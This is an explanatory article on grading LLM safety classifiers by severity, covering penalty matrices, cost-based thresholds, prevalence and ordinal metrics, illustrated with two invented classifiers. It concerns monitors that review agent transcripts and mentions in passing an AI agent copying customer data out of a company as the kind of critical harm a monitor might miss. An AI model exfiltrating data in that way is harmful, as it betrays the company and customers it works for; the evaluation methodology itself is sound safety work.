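# Asymmetric and Ordinal Error Costs in Grading Safety Classifiers

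## Severity scales and the errors a classifier can make on them

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or moderator, is a model that labels text or behaviour as harmless or harmful. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) use these classifiers to check what users type, what the LLM answers, and sometimes the whole transcript of what an agent did. Most classifiers give a yes-or-no answer. For example, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, one of the guards that *TRACE* (2026) describes, labels each prompt and each response safe or unsafe, and adds a risk category when the label is unsafe.

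Some classifiers also grade severity. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a user who asks how to build a bomb. A chatbot might refuse, discuss the harm that bombs have done, outline the process in general terms, give step-by-step instructions, or give instructions along with links to materials and some encouragement. A binary label splits these responses into two groups and doesn't distinguish between the responses within each group. The *BingoGuard* scale assigns level 0 to safe responses and levels 1 to 4 to increasingly harmful ones.

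Platforms draw the line between safe and unsafe content in different places. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts X, which allows labeled consensual adult content, with Reddit communities that want posts fit for a general audience. One way to serve both is to ship two classifiers. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a Defensive variant, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and a Permissive variant, which counts it as safe. A severity scale is more flexible because each platform can set its own threshold on a single output.

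It is hard to give a yes-or-no guard the same flexibility afterwards. Ding and colleagues built a test set with five tiers, from benign to extreme, and drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable content in three places. A strict platform accepts only the benign tier, a moderate one also accepts the low tier, and a loose one accepts everything below high. They used validation data to adjust each open-source guard's cutoff separately for each kind of platform, but Qwen3Guard still scored 19.2% lower on user prompts for the loose platform than for the strict one.

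A binary classifier's confidence is also a poor proxy for severity. Yin and colleagues measured the probability that guards gave to the word "unsafe" when the response was unsafe. For Meta's LlamaGuard3, the average was above 0.9 at every severity level. For 279 queries with several responses each, they also compared the ranking of responses by probability with the ranking by severity. The two rankings disagreed on 56 queries for LlamaGuard3, 70 for another guard, MD-Judge, and 80 for their own BingoGuard. A classifier can be quite certain that a response is unsafe even when the harm is minor, as with a mild insult.

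The scale itself can also confuse how bad an item is with how sure we are that it is unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdicts of three existing guards to label requests and responses on five ordered levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". The two outer levels require a unanimous verdict, and the three middle ones record different patterns of disagreement. The levels are validly ordered, but mostly by how likely an item is to be unsafe. A mild violation that all three guards recognise would be placed at the top, so "level 5" does not mean "catastrophic".

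### Ordinal scales

A severity scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks level 3 as worse than level 2 and level 2 as worse than level 1 but doesn't measure how much worse. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) explains that an ordinal scale arises from ranking things and that any renumbering that keeps the ranks in order leaves the scale intact. Microsoft's content safety service, for example, grades text from 0 to 7 and on request merges neighbouring levels to return only 0, 2, 4 or 6. Microsoft intends the number to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be, but does not define a 6 as three times as bad as a 2.

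Renumbering the levels of an ordinal scale can change which batch of transcripts has the higher average severity, even if the order of the levels stays the same. Suppose one batch of three transcripts has levels 0, 0 and 3, and another has levels 1, 1 and 2. The first averages 1 and the second 1.33, so the second looks worse. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 3, the first batch averages 3.33 and looks worse than the second, which still averages 1.33. The medians remain 0 and 1. Stevens did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales, because they often lead to useful results in practice, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

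Developers choose the step sizes anyway, and usually make them equal. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on safeguards for Southeast Asian languages, the labelling model weights five ordered labels from Safe to Harmful. The developers give those labels the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, take the weighted average, and cut the result at 0.33 and 0.66 to get three final labels. Equal steps are a reasonable convenience, but they rest on the assumption that each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm, and a different assumption would move some items across the cuts.

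People also confuse neighbouring levels. Wang and colleagues showed annotators pairs of items and asked which was riskier. The annotators picked the item with the higher level in 61.8% of pairs that were one level apart and 80.2% of pairs that were two or more levels apart. So a classifier that is one step off has often made a mistake that a careful person might also make. An error of three steps on a four-level scale is much harder to excuse that way.

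### Misses, misgrades and false alarms

A confusion matrix is a table of how often each combination of true and assigned level occurs. Here the rows are true levels and the columns are the classifier's assigned levels, so correct grades lie on the diagonal. With four levels, twelve of the sixteen cells are errors. Cells to the left of the diagonal hold under-grading, where the assigned level is below the true one, and cells to the right hold over-grading.

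An error's consequences depend on the action threshold, the severity level at or above which content triggers an action, such as a block or a human review. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default filter for its hosted models blocks content at medium or high severity and lets low and safe content pass. Customers can raise or lower the threshold.

Microsoft also publishes sample texts for each level, and two are enough to show the three kinds of error under the default setting. In its sample of high-severity violence, someone who already has the explosives proposes a bomb threat against a hospital.

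- If the classifier grades that message low, the filter lets it through. This is a miss: under-grading that drops a harmful item below the action threshold, so that nobody acts on it.
- If the classifier grades it medium, the filter blocks it, though the grade is wrong. This is a misgrade: a wrong level on the correct side of the threshold.
- "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is a sample of safe text. If the classifier grades it medium, the filter blocks a thank-you note. This is a false alarm: a benign item at or above the threshold.

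A misgrade can still cause harm. If high-severity cases go straight to an emergency team and medium ones wait in a queue, the hospital threat, graded medium, waits in the queue. Whether an error is a misgrade or a miss also depends on the threshold. If a customer sets the filter to block only high-severity content, the medium grade on the hospital message becomes a miss, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

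### The binary measures

Most published scores ignore the levels and ask only whether the classifier flagged the item, meaning that it put the item at or above the threshold. With the threshold at level 1, this reduces the matrix to four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flagged, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it did not flag. False positives (FP) are benign items that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are benign items that it left alone. Four ratios follow:

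- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the classifier flags.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is high only when both are high, and true negatives play no part in it.

Accuracy is simpler still: the share of all items that the classifier got right. On a severity scale that means exactly the right level.

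Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a class. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives an example from card fraud. A classifier catches 99% of frauds and clears 99% of legitimate payments, but only one payment in 1,000 is a fraud. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 99 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate payments, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. Severe safety cases are often rare too, so a classifier with a low false-positive rate can still fill a review queue with mostly harmless material.

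Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which Hand and colleagues think is wrong for most problems. Researchers still use it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports an LLM-assisted survey of papers that evaluate binary classifiers. Accuracy appeared in about 56% of those at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and about 61% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds that authors often pick a metric without arguing for it, which can make the ranking of systems look arbitrary.

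### Classifiers A and B

In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, grade the same 1,000 transcripts on a scale from 0 (benign) to 3 (critical). Of these, 900 are truly at level 0, 60 at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The action threshold is level 1, so a human reads every transcript that the classifier puts at level 1 or higher.

Classifier A:

| True level | Assigned 0 | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 | Total |
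|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 890 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 (critical) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Classifier B:

| True level | Assigned 0 | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 850 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 (critical) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

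Classifier A assigns exactly the right level to 890 + 55 + 27 + 2 = 974 transcripts, an accuracy of 97.4%. Classifier B does so for 850 + 45 + 20 + 7 = 922, or 92.2%. A program that labeled every transcript benign would reach 90%.

For the binary measures, A flags 87 of the 100 harmful transcripts and 10 benign ones, so its F1 is 174 / (174 + 10 + 13), or 0.88. B flags all 100 harmful transcripts and 50 benign ones, so its F1 is 200 / (200 + 50 + 0), or 0.80.

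| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact level) | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| F1 for flagging | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Misgrades | 3 | 28 |
| Misses | 13 | 0 |
| Misses at level 3 | 8 | 0 |

A scores better than B on accuracy, precision, false-positive rate and F1, mostly by a comfortable margin, so a team that compared only accuracy and F1 would deploy A. But A gives 8 of the 10 critical transcripts a 0, the lowest grade, and no human ever reads them. B misses none of the critical transcripts. The lowest grade it gives any of them is 2, which it gives to three, and a reviewer sees all three. B also has higher recall, but recall wouldn't show that A misses critical transcripts, because A's recall would still be 0.87 if all 13 of its misses were at level 1.

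Even A's lead on F1 depends on the threshold. If humans read only transcripts graded 2 or higher, and "harmful" means a true level of 2 or 3, the same matrices give a different result. A flags 29 of the 40 harmful transcripts and no others, while B flags all 40 plus 15 from level 1. Their F1 scores are then 0.841 and 0.842, which is practically a tie.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, give a similar example, in which a factory chooses between two classifiers for sorting electronic components. One scores higher on most of the usual metrics, including accuracy (75% against 62%). In a trial, it loses 3.5 units of money per component, while the other earns 3.5. One kind of mistake is far more expensive than the other, and the popular metrics leave out that difference.

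The factory could decide by counting money, but it is less obvious what to count when comparing A and B. B makes 40 more false alarms and 25 more misgrades than A, but it avoids 13 of A's misses, 8 of them critical. On a gaming forum where level 3 means especially foul language, reviewers might well prefer A, which sends them 97 transcripts instead of 150. If level 3 means that an AI agent has copied customer data out of a company, eight unread transcripts could be a disaster, and reading 53 extra ones is a small burden by comparison. Accuracy and F1 are the same in both settings. A penalty matrix can reflect the difference between the settings because it sets a penalty for each pair of true and assigned levels. Metrics for ordered labels at least treat a 3 graded as 0 as a larger error than a 3 graded as 2. Which classifier is better, and for whom, depends on how serious each kind of error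 is, and someone has to decide that first.

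## Putting a price on each error: the penalty matrix and where its numbers come from

A penalty matrix, or cost matrix, is laid out like a confusion matrix, with costs in place of counts. Here is an invented one for classifiers A and B, in which one unit is the cost of a reviewer reading a benign transcript.

| True level | Assigned 0 | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
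| 0 (benign) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (critical) | 100 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Missing a critical transcript carries the same penalty as a hundred wasted reviews. Grading the transcript 2 carries a penalty of only 2 units, because a reviewer still sees it, perhaps a little late.

A classifier's total penalty is the sum of the counts in its confusion matrix, each multiplied by the matching penalty. A's 10 false alarms add 10, its five misses at level 1 add 25, its three misgrades add 3 and its eight critical misses add 800, for a total of 838. B's total is 50 + 15 + 10 + 6 = 81. Under this matrix, B's penalty is about a tenth of A's, even though A has the higher accuracy and F1.

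### Choosing the cheapest grade

The same matrix can help to choose a grade in the first place. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule. The classifier estimates how probable each true level is, and the expected cost of a grade is a sum over those levels:

Expected cost of grade j = sum over true levels i of (probability of level i) × (penalty for grading level i as j)

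The best grade is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a transcript has a 90% chance of being benign, 5% of being level 1, 3% of being level 2 and 2% of being critical. Then:

- Grade 0 costs 0.05 × 5 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.85.
- Grade 1 costs 0.90 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.01.
- Grade 2 costs 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.89.
- Grade 3 costs 0.90 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.03 × 1 = 2.83.

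Grade 1 has the lowest expected penalty, so a human should read the transcript even though it is very probably benign. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number changes none of these choices, so it doesn't matter whether the unit is a dollar or a minute. But some matrices lead to poor choices. If a team worried about misses sets the penalty for all over-grading to zero, grade 3 never carries a higher penalty than any other grade, and the rule can assign it to every transcript.

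Elkan also warns against measuring a matrix's cells from different baselines. A published dataset of German loan applicants came with a matrix in which rejecting a good customer costs 1 (the lost profit), lending to a bad one costs 5 (the lost principal), and correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose a bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and rejects one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, so it is down 4. If instead it lends to four customers who all repay, it is up 4. The bank's cash differs by 8 between the two cases, but the matrix gives them costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. Rejecting a good customer leaves the bank with the same cash as rejecting a bad one, so those two cells should hold the same number.

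The German matrix gives the wrong totals, but it still leads to the right action for any single applicant, because that choice depends only on the difference in penalty between lending and rejecting for each kind of customer. The matrix for A and B has a similar limit. It gives correctly flagged transcripts a penalty of 0, even though a reviewer spends time on them too. The matrix still works for choosing grades, provided that the 100 for a critical miss measures how much worse a miss is than a catch after counting the review time. But the total leaves out the time spent on correct flags, so it is unsuitable for planning staffing.

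### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

With only two classes, the rule reduces to a cutoff on one probability. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

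If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 9), so the team should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cutoff as a willingness to accept nine false positives for each true positive. With equal costs the cutoff is 50%, which learning algorithms built to maximise accuracy use implicitly.

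On a severity scale, the cutoff for flagging a transcript depends on how severe the possible harm is. Under the invented matrix, a transcript that is either benign or level 1 should be flagged if the chance of level 1 exceeds one in six, or about 17%. If it is either benign or critical, a 1% chance of critical is enough. If a guard reports only a 5% chance of "unsafe", the team can't tell whether to flag the transcript, because 5% is above the cutoff for critical harm but below the cutoff for level 1.

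These cutoffs also assume that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the items given a 10% chance of being harmful really is harmful. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking items in roughly the right order, and suggests finding a working cutoff for them by experiment. Another common approach is to change the training data. To move a classifier's effective cutoff from 50% to 10%, a developer would keep only one in nine benign training examples. Elkan proves the formula behind that number but argues that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

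### Why the total depends on prevalence

The cutoff F / (F + M) doesn't depend on how common harmful items are, but the total cost does. For a yes-or-no classifier, the expected cost per item is:

M × (share of items that are harmful) × (share of those missed) + F × (share that are benign) × (false-positive rate)

In the test, 100 of 1,000 transcripts were harmful. Suppose live traffic has 100 harmful transcripts among 100,000, and A and B assign grades at the same rates for each level as they did in the test. The costs of errors on harmful transcripts stay the same, but A's false alarms rise from 10 to 1,110 and B's from 50 to 5,550.

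| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts, 10% harmful | 838 | 81 |
| 100,000 transcripts, 0.1% harmful | 1,938 | 5,581 |

A now has the lower total penalty, although the penalty matrix and the classifiers' behaviour haven't changed. A team that measures penalties on a test set rich in harmful items therefore needs to reweight each level by its share of real traffic before trusting the total.

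The probabilities need correcting too. Elkan derives a correction for when the mix of classes changes but the items within each class look the same as before. For example, suppose a transcript has a 50% chance of being harmful when 10% of all transcripts are harmful. If only 0.1% are harmful, the same transcript's chance falls to about 0.9%, well below a 10% cutoff. The correction fails if the harmful items themselves change, say because attackers have found a new way to disguise them.

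### Harm, reviewers' time and policy

Filling in the penalty matrix is harder than calculating with it, and the numbers are most reliable where errors cost money. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Some of these values depend on the size of the payment, so the cutoff does too. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $100 payment only when it is above 15.5%.

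Nobody has a price list for hate speech. One alternative is to ask the people affected, as Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, did with 160 survey participants. They showed people 40 tweets, along with the decisions of a fictional social network, and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half of the participants could answer with any number they liked, so that twice the number would mean twice the feeling. The researchers rescaled these answers and summarised them as follows:

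| Decision | Average value to users |
|---|---|
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |
| Harmless post flagged | −16.69 |
| Post sent to a human moderator | −4.82 |
| Hateful post flagged | +18.15 |
| Harmless post allowed | +36.32 |

If only the errors count, the cutoff is 16.69 / (16.69 + 28.08), or 37%. If correct decisions count as well, the gap between right and wrong is 46.23 for a hateful post and 53.01 for a harmless one, which raises the cutoff to 53%. So the same answers can justify flagging some posts that are probably harmless, if correct decisions are merely what users expect, or leaving up some that are probably hateful, if correct decisions earn credit. Lammerts and colleagues write that users minded false alarms more than misses, but their figures show the opposite. I take the survey as evidence that people can put numbers on these errors, but I am more cautious about the numbers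 themselves. The survey also leaves out the moderators who have to read the hate speech.

The easiest way to set the penalty for a false alarm is to measure the reviewer time it takes up. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) describes a similar approach in research on card fraud, where a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment and a false alarm costs a fixed sum for the investigation. If a moderator needs six minutes per transcript, then making the penalty for a miss nine times the penalty for a false alarm means accepting 54 minutes of needless reading to catch one more harmful transcript. Moderators and their managers can judge that trade-off much more easily than an abstract "9".

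A price per review makes less sense when the review team has no spare hours. If moderators can read only 100 transcripts a day, they can't read all 150 that B flags, and the useful measure is how many of the 100 they read are harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* treats this as a separate problem, in which a fixed quota makes the decisions depend on each other, and recommends measures such as precision among the top-ranked items.

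A stated policy can also supply the ratio, sometimes even when nobody has written the ratio down. A rule to act above probability t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) scores the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thunderstorm forecasts using the Bureau's three outlook categories. The categories change at probabilities of roughly 10% and 30%, so they suit users for whom a missed storm is about 9 times or 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A safety team could write a similar rule, such as "a human reads anything with at least a 2% chance of being critical", which would imply a ratio of 49 to 1.

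### Costs taken from annotators' agreement

Kang and Mussmann propose a way to get a separate cost for every item without asking anyone about harm. If ten annotators all call a comment toxic, a classifier that disagrees has clearly failed. If they split 6–4, either answer is defensible. So the cost of getting an item wrong is the strength of the annotators' agreement:

Cost of item i = | log( (yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1) ) |

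With natural logarithms, an error on a 10–0 item costs 2.40 and an error on a 6–4 item costs 0.34, about a seventh as much. An error on a 5–5 item costs nothing. Normalized excess cost (NEC) is then the share of all the possible cost that the classifier incurs:

NEC = (sum of the costs of the items it got wrong) / (sum of the costs of all items)

If every item has the same cost, NEC is simply the error rate.

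On Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments labeled for toxicity, a simple word-based classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but an NEC of 1.8%. Most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators had also disagreed about. The gap was smaller elsewhere, such as on photographs of turkeys that might have injuries, where the error rate was 6.7% and the NEC was 4.2%.

Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of training on these costs as well, to make the clear cases count most, but none helped consistently. Weighting each training example by its cost moved the NEC from 1.76% to 1.79% on Jigsaw and from 4.16% to 3.55% on the turkeys, and made it worse on a set of plant photographs. Weighting did help on artificial data in which the cost was easy to predict from the input, so it may have done little on real data because the cost there is harder to predict.

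A low NEC does not necessarily mean that a classifier is useful. One training method failed so badly on Jigsaw that the classifier gave nearly every comment the same label, for an NEC of 97.3%. Giving every comment the opposite label would therefore result in an NEC of about 2.7%. Toxic comments are the minority and tend to have low costs, so that opposite label must be "not toxic". So a filter that never flags anything would have an NEC less than one percentage point worse than the trained classifier's.

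The method also assumes that agreement reflects importance. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that this may not always hold, and that people could misuse it to excuse poor performance on items that affect groups with few annotators. They argue that NEC is still more informative than the error rate as long as the costs are in the right order. But the order can be wrong when annotators disagree about severe items. For example, five of ten annotators might think that a chatbot's reply to a veiled mention of suicide encourages the user, while the other five think it is harmless. Missing that reply would have a cost of 0, while missing a mild insult that all ten recognise would have a cost of 2.40.

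Some evidence suggests that disputes like this are common among severe cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on five-point scales, after training together on the rubric for 90 minutes. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points where the risk was supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 where it was supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. Disagreement was higher only for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about high-severity messages than about low or moderate ones. These gaps are modest and come from only three raters, but they are evidence against the premise, though they don't make a suicidal user less important. In interviews, the psychiatrists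 gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One looked first for direct harm, while another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat.

The votes are more useful as evidence of how likely an item is to be harmful, while the penalty matrix still sets how serious each error is. If a 5–5 split means the reply has roughly a 50% chance of being critical and a 50% chance of being benign, the expected penalty under the invented matrix is 50 for grade 0 and 2.5 for grade 1, so a human should read the reply.

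### Are the weights arbitrary?

One objection is that the penalties are a matter of opinion. In medicine, *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two kinds of error as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Two careful teams could fill in the matrix for A and B quite differently, and a team with a favourite classifier could choose penalties that make it score best.

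However, accuracy also assigns weights to errors, and they are all equal. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives the example of criminal sentencing, where equal weights would make wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as wrongful release. For A and B, equal weights mean that a critical transcript graded 0 costs the same as a level-1 transcript graded 2, so A's total is 26 and B's is 78. Few people would deliberately choose those penalties. The area under the ROC curve, another popular score, measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above benign ones. When a team uses it for independent decisions, the weights depend on the classifier's own scores, which is hardly less arbitrary.

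Weights are unavoidable, but that doesn't make any particular matrix right, and a careless one can be worse than equal weights. Some scoring methods weight each level by its rarity instead of by a judgment about harm, but a rare level isn't necessarily a harmful one. To guard against penalties chosen to favour a particular classifier, evaluators can publish the penalty matrix before running the test and the confusion matrices with the results, so that anyone who disagrees with the penalties can recalculate the scores.

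### When nobody agrees on a ratio

A team can also report the total penalty over a range of ratios. If we ignore misgrades and set the penalty at 1 for a false alarm and m for a miss, A's total penalty on the 1,000 test transcripts is 10 + 13m, while B's is 50 whatever m is.

| Cost of a miss (m) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 50 |
| 3 | 49 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 50 |
| 9 | 127 | 50 |

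The totals are equal at m = 3.1, so people who think a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and people who think it is 50 times as bad can both choose B without agreeing on the ratio.

Cost curves turn this kind of table into a graph. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) combines the unknown costs and the unknown prevalence into a single number between 0 and 1, which goes on the horizontal axis. Expected cost, also scaled to between 0 and 1, goes on the vertical axis. Each classifier is a straight line, and the lower line at any point belongs to the better classifier. In an example on credit screening, the lines for a full decision tree and a one-question rule cross at about 0.45, with the tree better to the left and the rule better to the right. The lines for A and B cross at about 0.25, which corresponds to the ratio of 3.1 if 10% of transcripts are harmful and to a ratio of about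 340 if 0.1% are.

A Murphy diagram does something similar for classifiers that output probabilities, plotting the average penalty against the decision threshold θ. A harmful item with a probability at or below θ gets a penalty of 2(1 − θ), and a benign item with a probability above θ gets a penalty of 2θ. The area under the curve is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. If one classifier's curve is never above another's, that classifier is at least as good at every threshold, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls dominance. If the curves cross, two scores that both reward honest probabilities can rank the classifiers differently.

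Loveday and colleagues found such a crossing in the thunderstorm forecasts. The official forecasts, which meteorologists had adjusted by hand, were worse than the automated ones for thresholds between 22% and 29%, and similar or better elsewhere. The meteorologists had regularly kept probabilities just under 30% to match the outlook categories, which helped users who act at 30% but hurt those who act slightly below it. A single overall score would not have shown this.

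Doctors more often use decision curves, which show net benefit at each threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false positives / n)

Here n is the number of items. At a 10% threshold, A's net benefit is 0.086 and B's is 0.094, so B's advantage is equivalent to about nine extra catches per 1,000 transcripts with no extra false alarms. At 50%, A's net benefit is 0.077 and B's is 0.050. A decision curve also shows the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing, and a classifier that can't beat both isn't worth using at that threshold. Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and the cost shown in a Murphy diagram always rank the same classifier higher at any one threshold. Averages across thresholds can rank classifiers differently, because a decision curve holds the cost of a miss fixed while a Murphy diagram holds the sum of the two costs fixed.

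The range of thresholds should be realistic. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives an example from breast cancer prevention, where guidelines and researchers have suggested offering a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, adjusted to work well near 2%, had the worst Brier score of four models over all thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others). It had the lowest cost when averaged only between 1.66% and 3%, so its poor overall score came from thresholds that no doctor would use.

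All of these curves are for yes-or-no decisions, and a four-level matrix has twelve penalties, too many for one axis. A team can still vary the most disputed penalty and hold the others fixed. In the invented matrix, B has a lower total penalty than A on the test set whenever a critical miss is penalized more than 5.4 times as heavily as a false alarm. In the traffic where only 0.1% of transcripts are harmful, that threshold is 555. A team that can't agree on whether the ratio should be 50 or 100 could still deploy B on data like the test set and A on the low-harm traffic, because both ratios lead to the same choices.

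## Metrics that measure how far off a grade is

A team without a penalty matrix can score its classifier with an existing metric for ordered labels. Most of these metrics penalize an error more the further the assigned level is from the true one. A team that picks one therefore accepts the penalties built into it.

### Mean absolute error and within-one accuracy

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of levels between the assigned grade and the true one:

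MAE = (sum over all items of |assigned level − true level|) / (number of items)

Classifier A makes 18 errors of one step and eight of three steps, so its MAE is (18 + 24) / 1,000 = 0.042. B makes 78 errors, all of one step, so its MAE is 0.078. Lower is better, so A scores better than B on this metric. The case for MAE is modest. *Classification of Ordinal Data* calls losses that grow with the distance more natural than a plain error count "in the absence of better information".

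Mean squared error (MSE) squares each distance before averaging, so a three-step error counts as 9 instead of 3. A's MSE is 0.090 and B's is still 0.078, so B scores better. If a three-step error counts x times as much as a one-step error, A's total is 18 + 8x and B's is 78, which are equal at x = 7.5. MAE uses x = 3, which favors A, and MSE uses x = 9, which favors B. Neither value is based on what a critical transcript contains.

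Within-one accuracy is the share of items whose grade is at most one level off. *MetaPersona* (2026), a project on simulating survey respondents, reports it alongside MAE for questions with five ordered answers. A scores 99.2% and B scores 100%. The 0.8-point gap consists of eight of the ten critical transcripts, which A graded more than one level off. The metric also counts a level-1 transcript graded 0 as a success, although nobody will read a transcript with that grade. A program that graded everything 0 would score 96%.

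### Giving each level the same weight

Because 900 of the 1,000 transcripts are benign, MAE mostly measures performance on benign transcripts. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009), in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, proposed calculating MAE separately for each true level and then averaging the results:

Macro-averaged MAE = (sum over levels of the MAE among items truly at that level) / (number of levels)

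| True level | MAE for A | MAE for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| 3 (critical) | 2.400 | 0.300 |
| Average of the four | 0.65 | 0.23 |

A is better at three of the four levels and still has by far the worse average, because of what happens at level 3.

Baccianella and colleagues were worried about programs that give every item the same grade. In their set of hotel reviews, 45% of reviewers gave five stars and 34.5% gave four. A model trained to predict the reviewers' scores for value for money had an MAE of 0.847, while giving every review the same well-chosen score had an MAE of only 0.756. With macro-averaging, the model had the lower error, 1.085 against 1.200. *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification* (Sakai, 2021) describes a starker case from a 2016 contest on rating the sentiment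 of tweets, where a baseline that always answered "neutral" ranked first of 12 systems by MAE and tenth by macro-averaged MAE.

Macro-averaging makes each critical transcript count 90 times as much as a benign one, only because there are 90 times as many benign ones. If the test set had 100 critical transcripts instead of ten, the factor would be 9. *An experimental study of different ordinal regression methods and measures* (Gutierrez, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, 2012) examines a stricter variant that reports only the highest MAE of any level, which is 2.40 for A and 0.33 for B.

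### Weighted kappa

Kappa measures how much better two sets of labels agree than they would by chance. The original version treats all disagreements alike. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave each kind of disagreement its own weight, and the paper's full title already mentions "partial credit". The formula is:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (sum over cells of weight × observed count) / (sum over cells of weight × expected count)

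The expected count for a cell is the number of items at the cell's true level, times the number the classifier put at the cell's assigned level, divided by the total number of items. For example, A gives 903 transcripts a 0, so chance would put 10 × 903 / 1,000 = 9.03 of the ten critical transcripts there. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Any program that gives every item the same grade scores 0.

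Linear weights equal the distance between the levels, and quadratic weights equal its square.

| | Observed, A | Expected, A | Kappa, A | Observed, B | Expected, B | Kappa, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 42 | 256.2 | 0.84 | 78 | 337.3 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic weights | 90 | 425.6 | 0.79 | 78 | 603.4 | 0.87 |

A is ahead with linear weights and B with quadratic ones. Quadratic kappa compares the squared error with the squared error expected by chance (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). If B had the same expected squared error as A, its kappa would be 0.82, so only about a third of B's lead comes from its smaller squared error. The rest arises because B gives high grades more often, which raises the squared error expected by chance.

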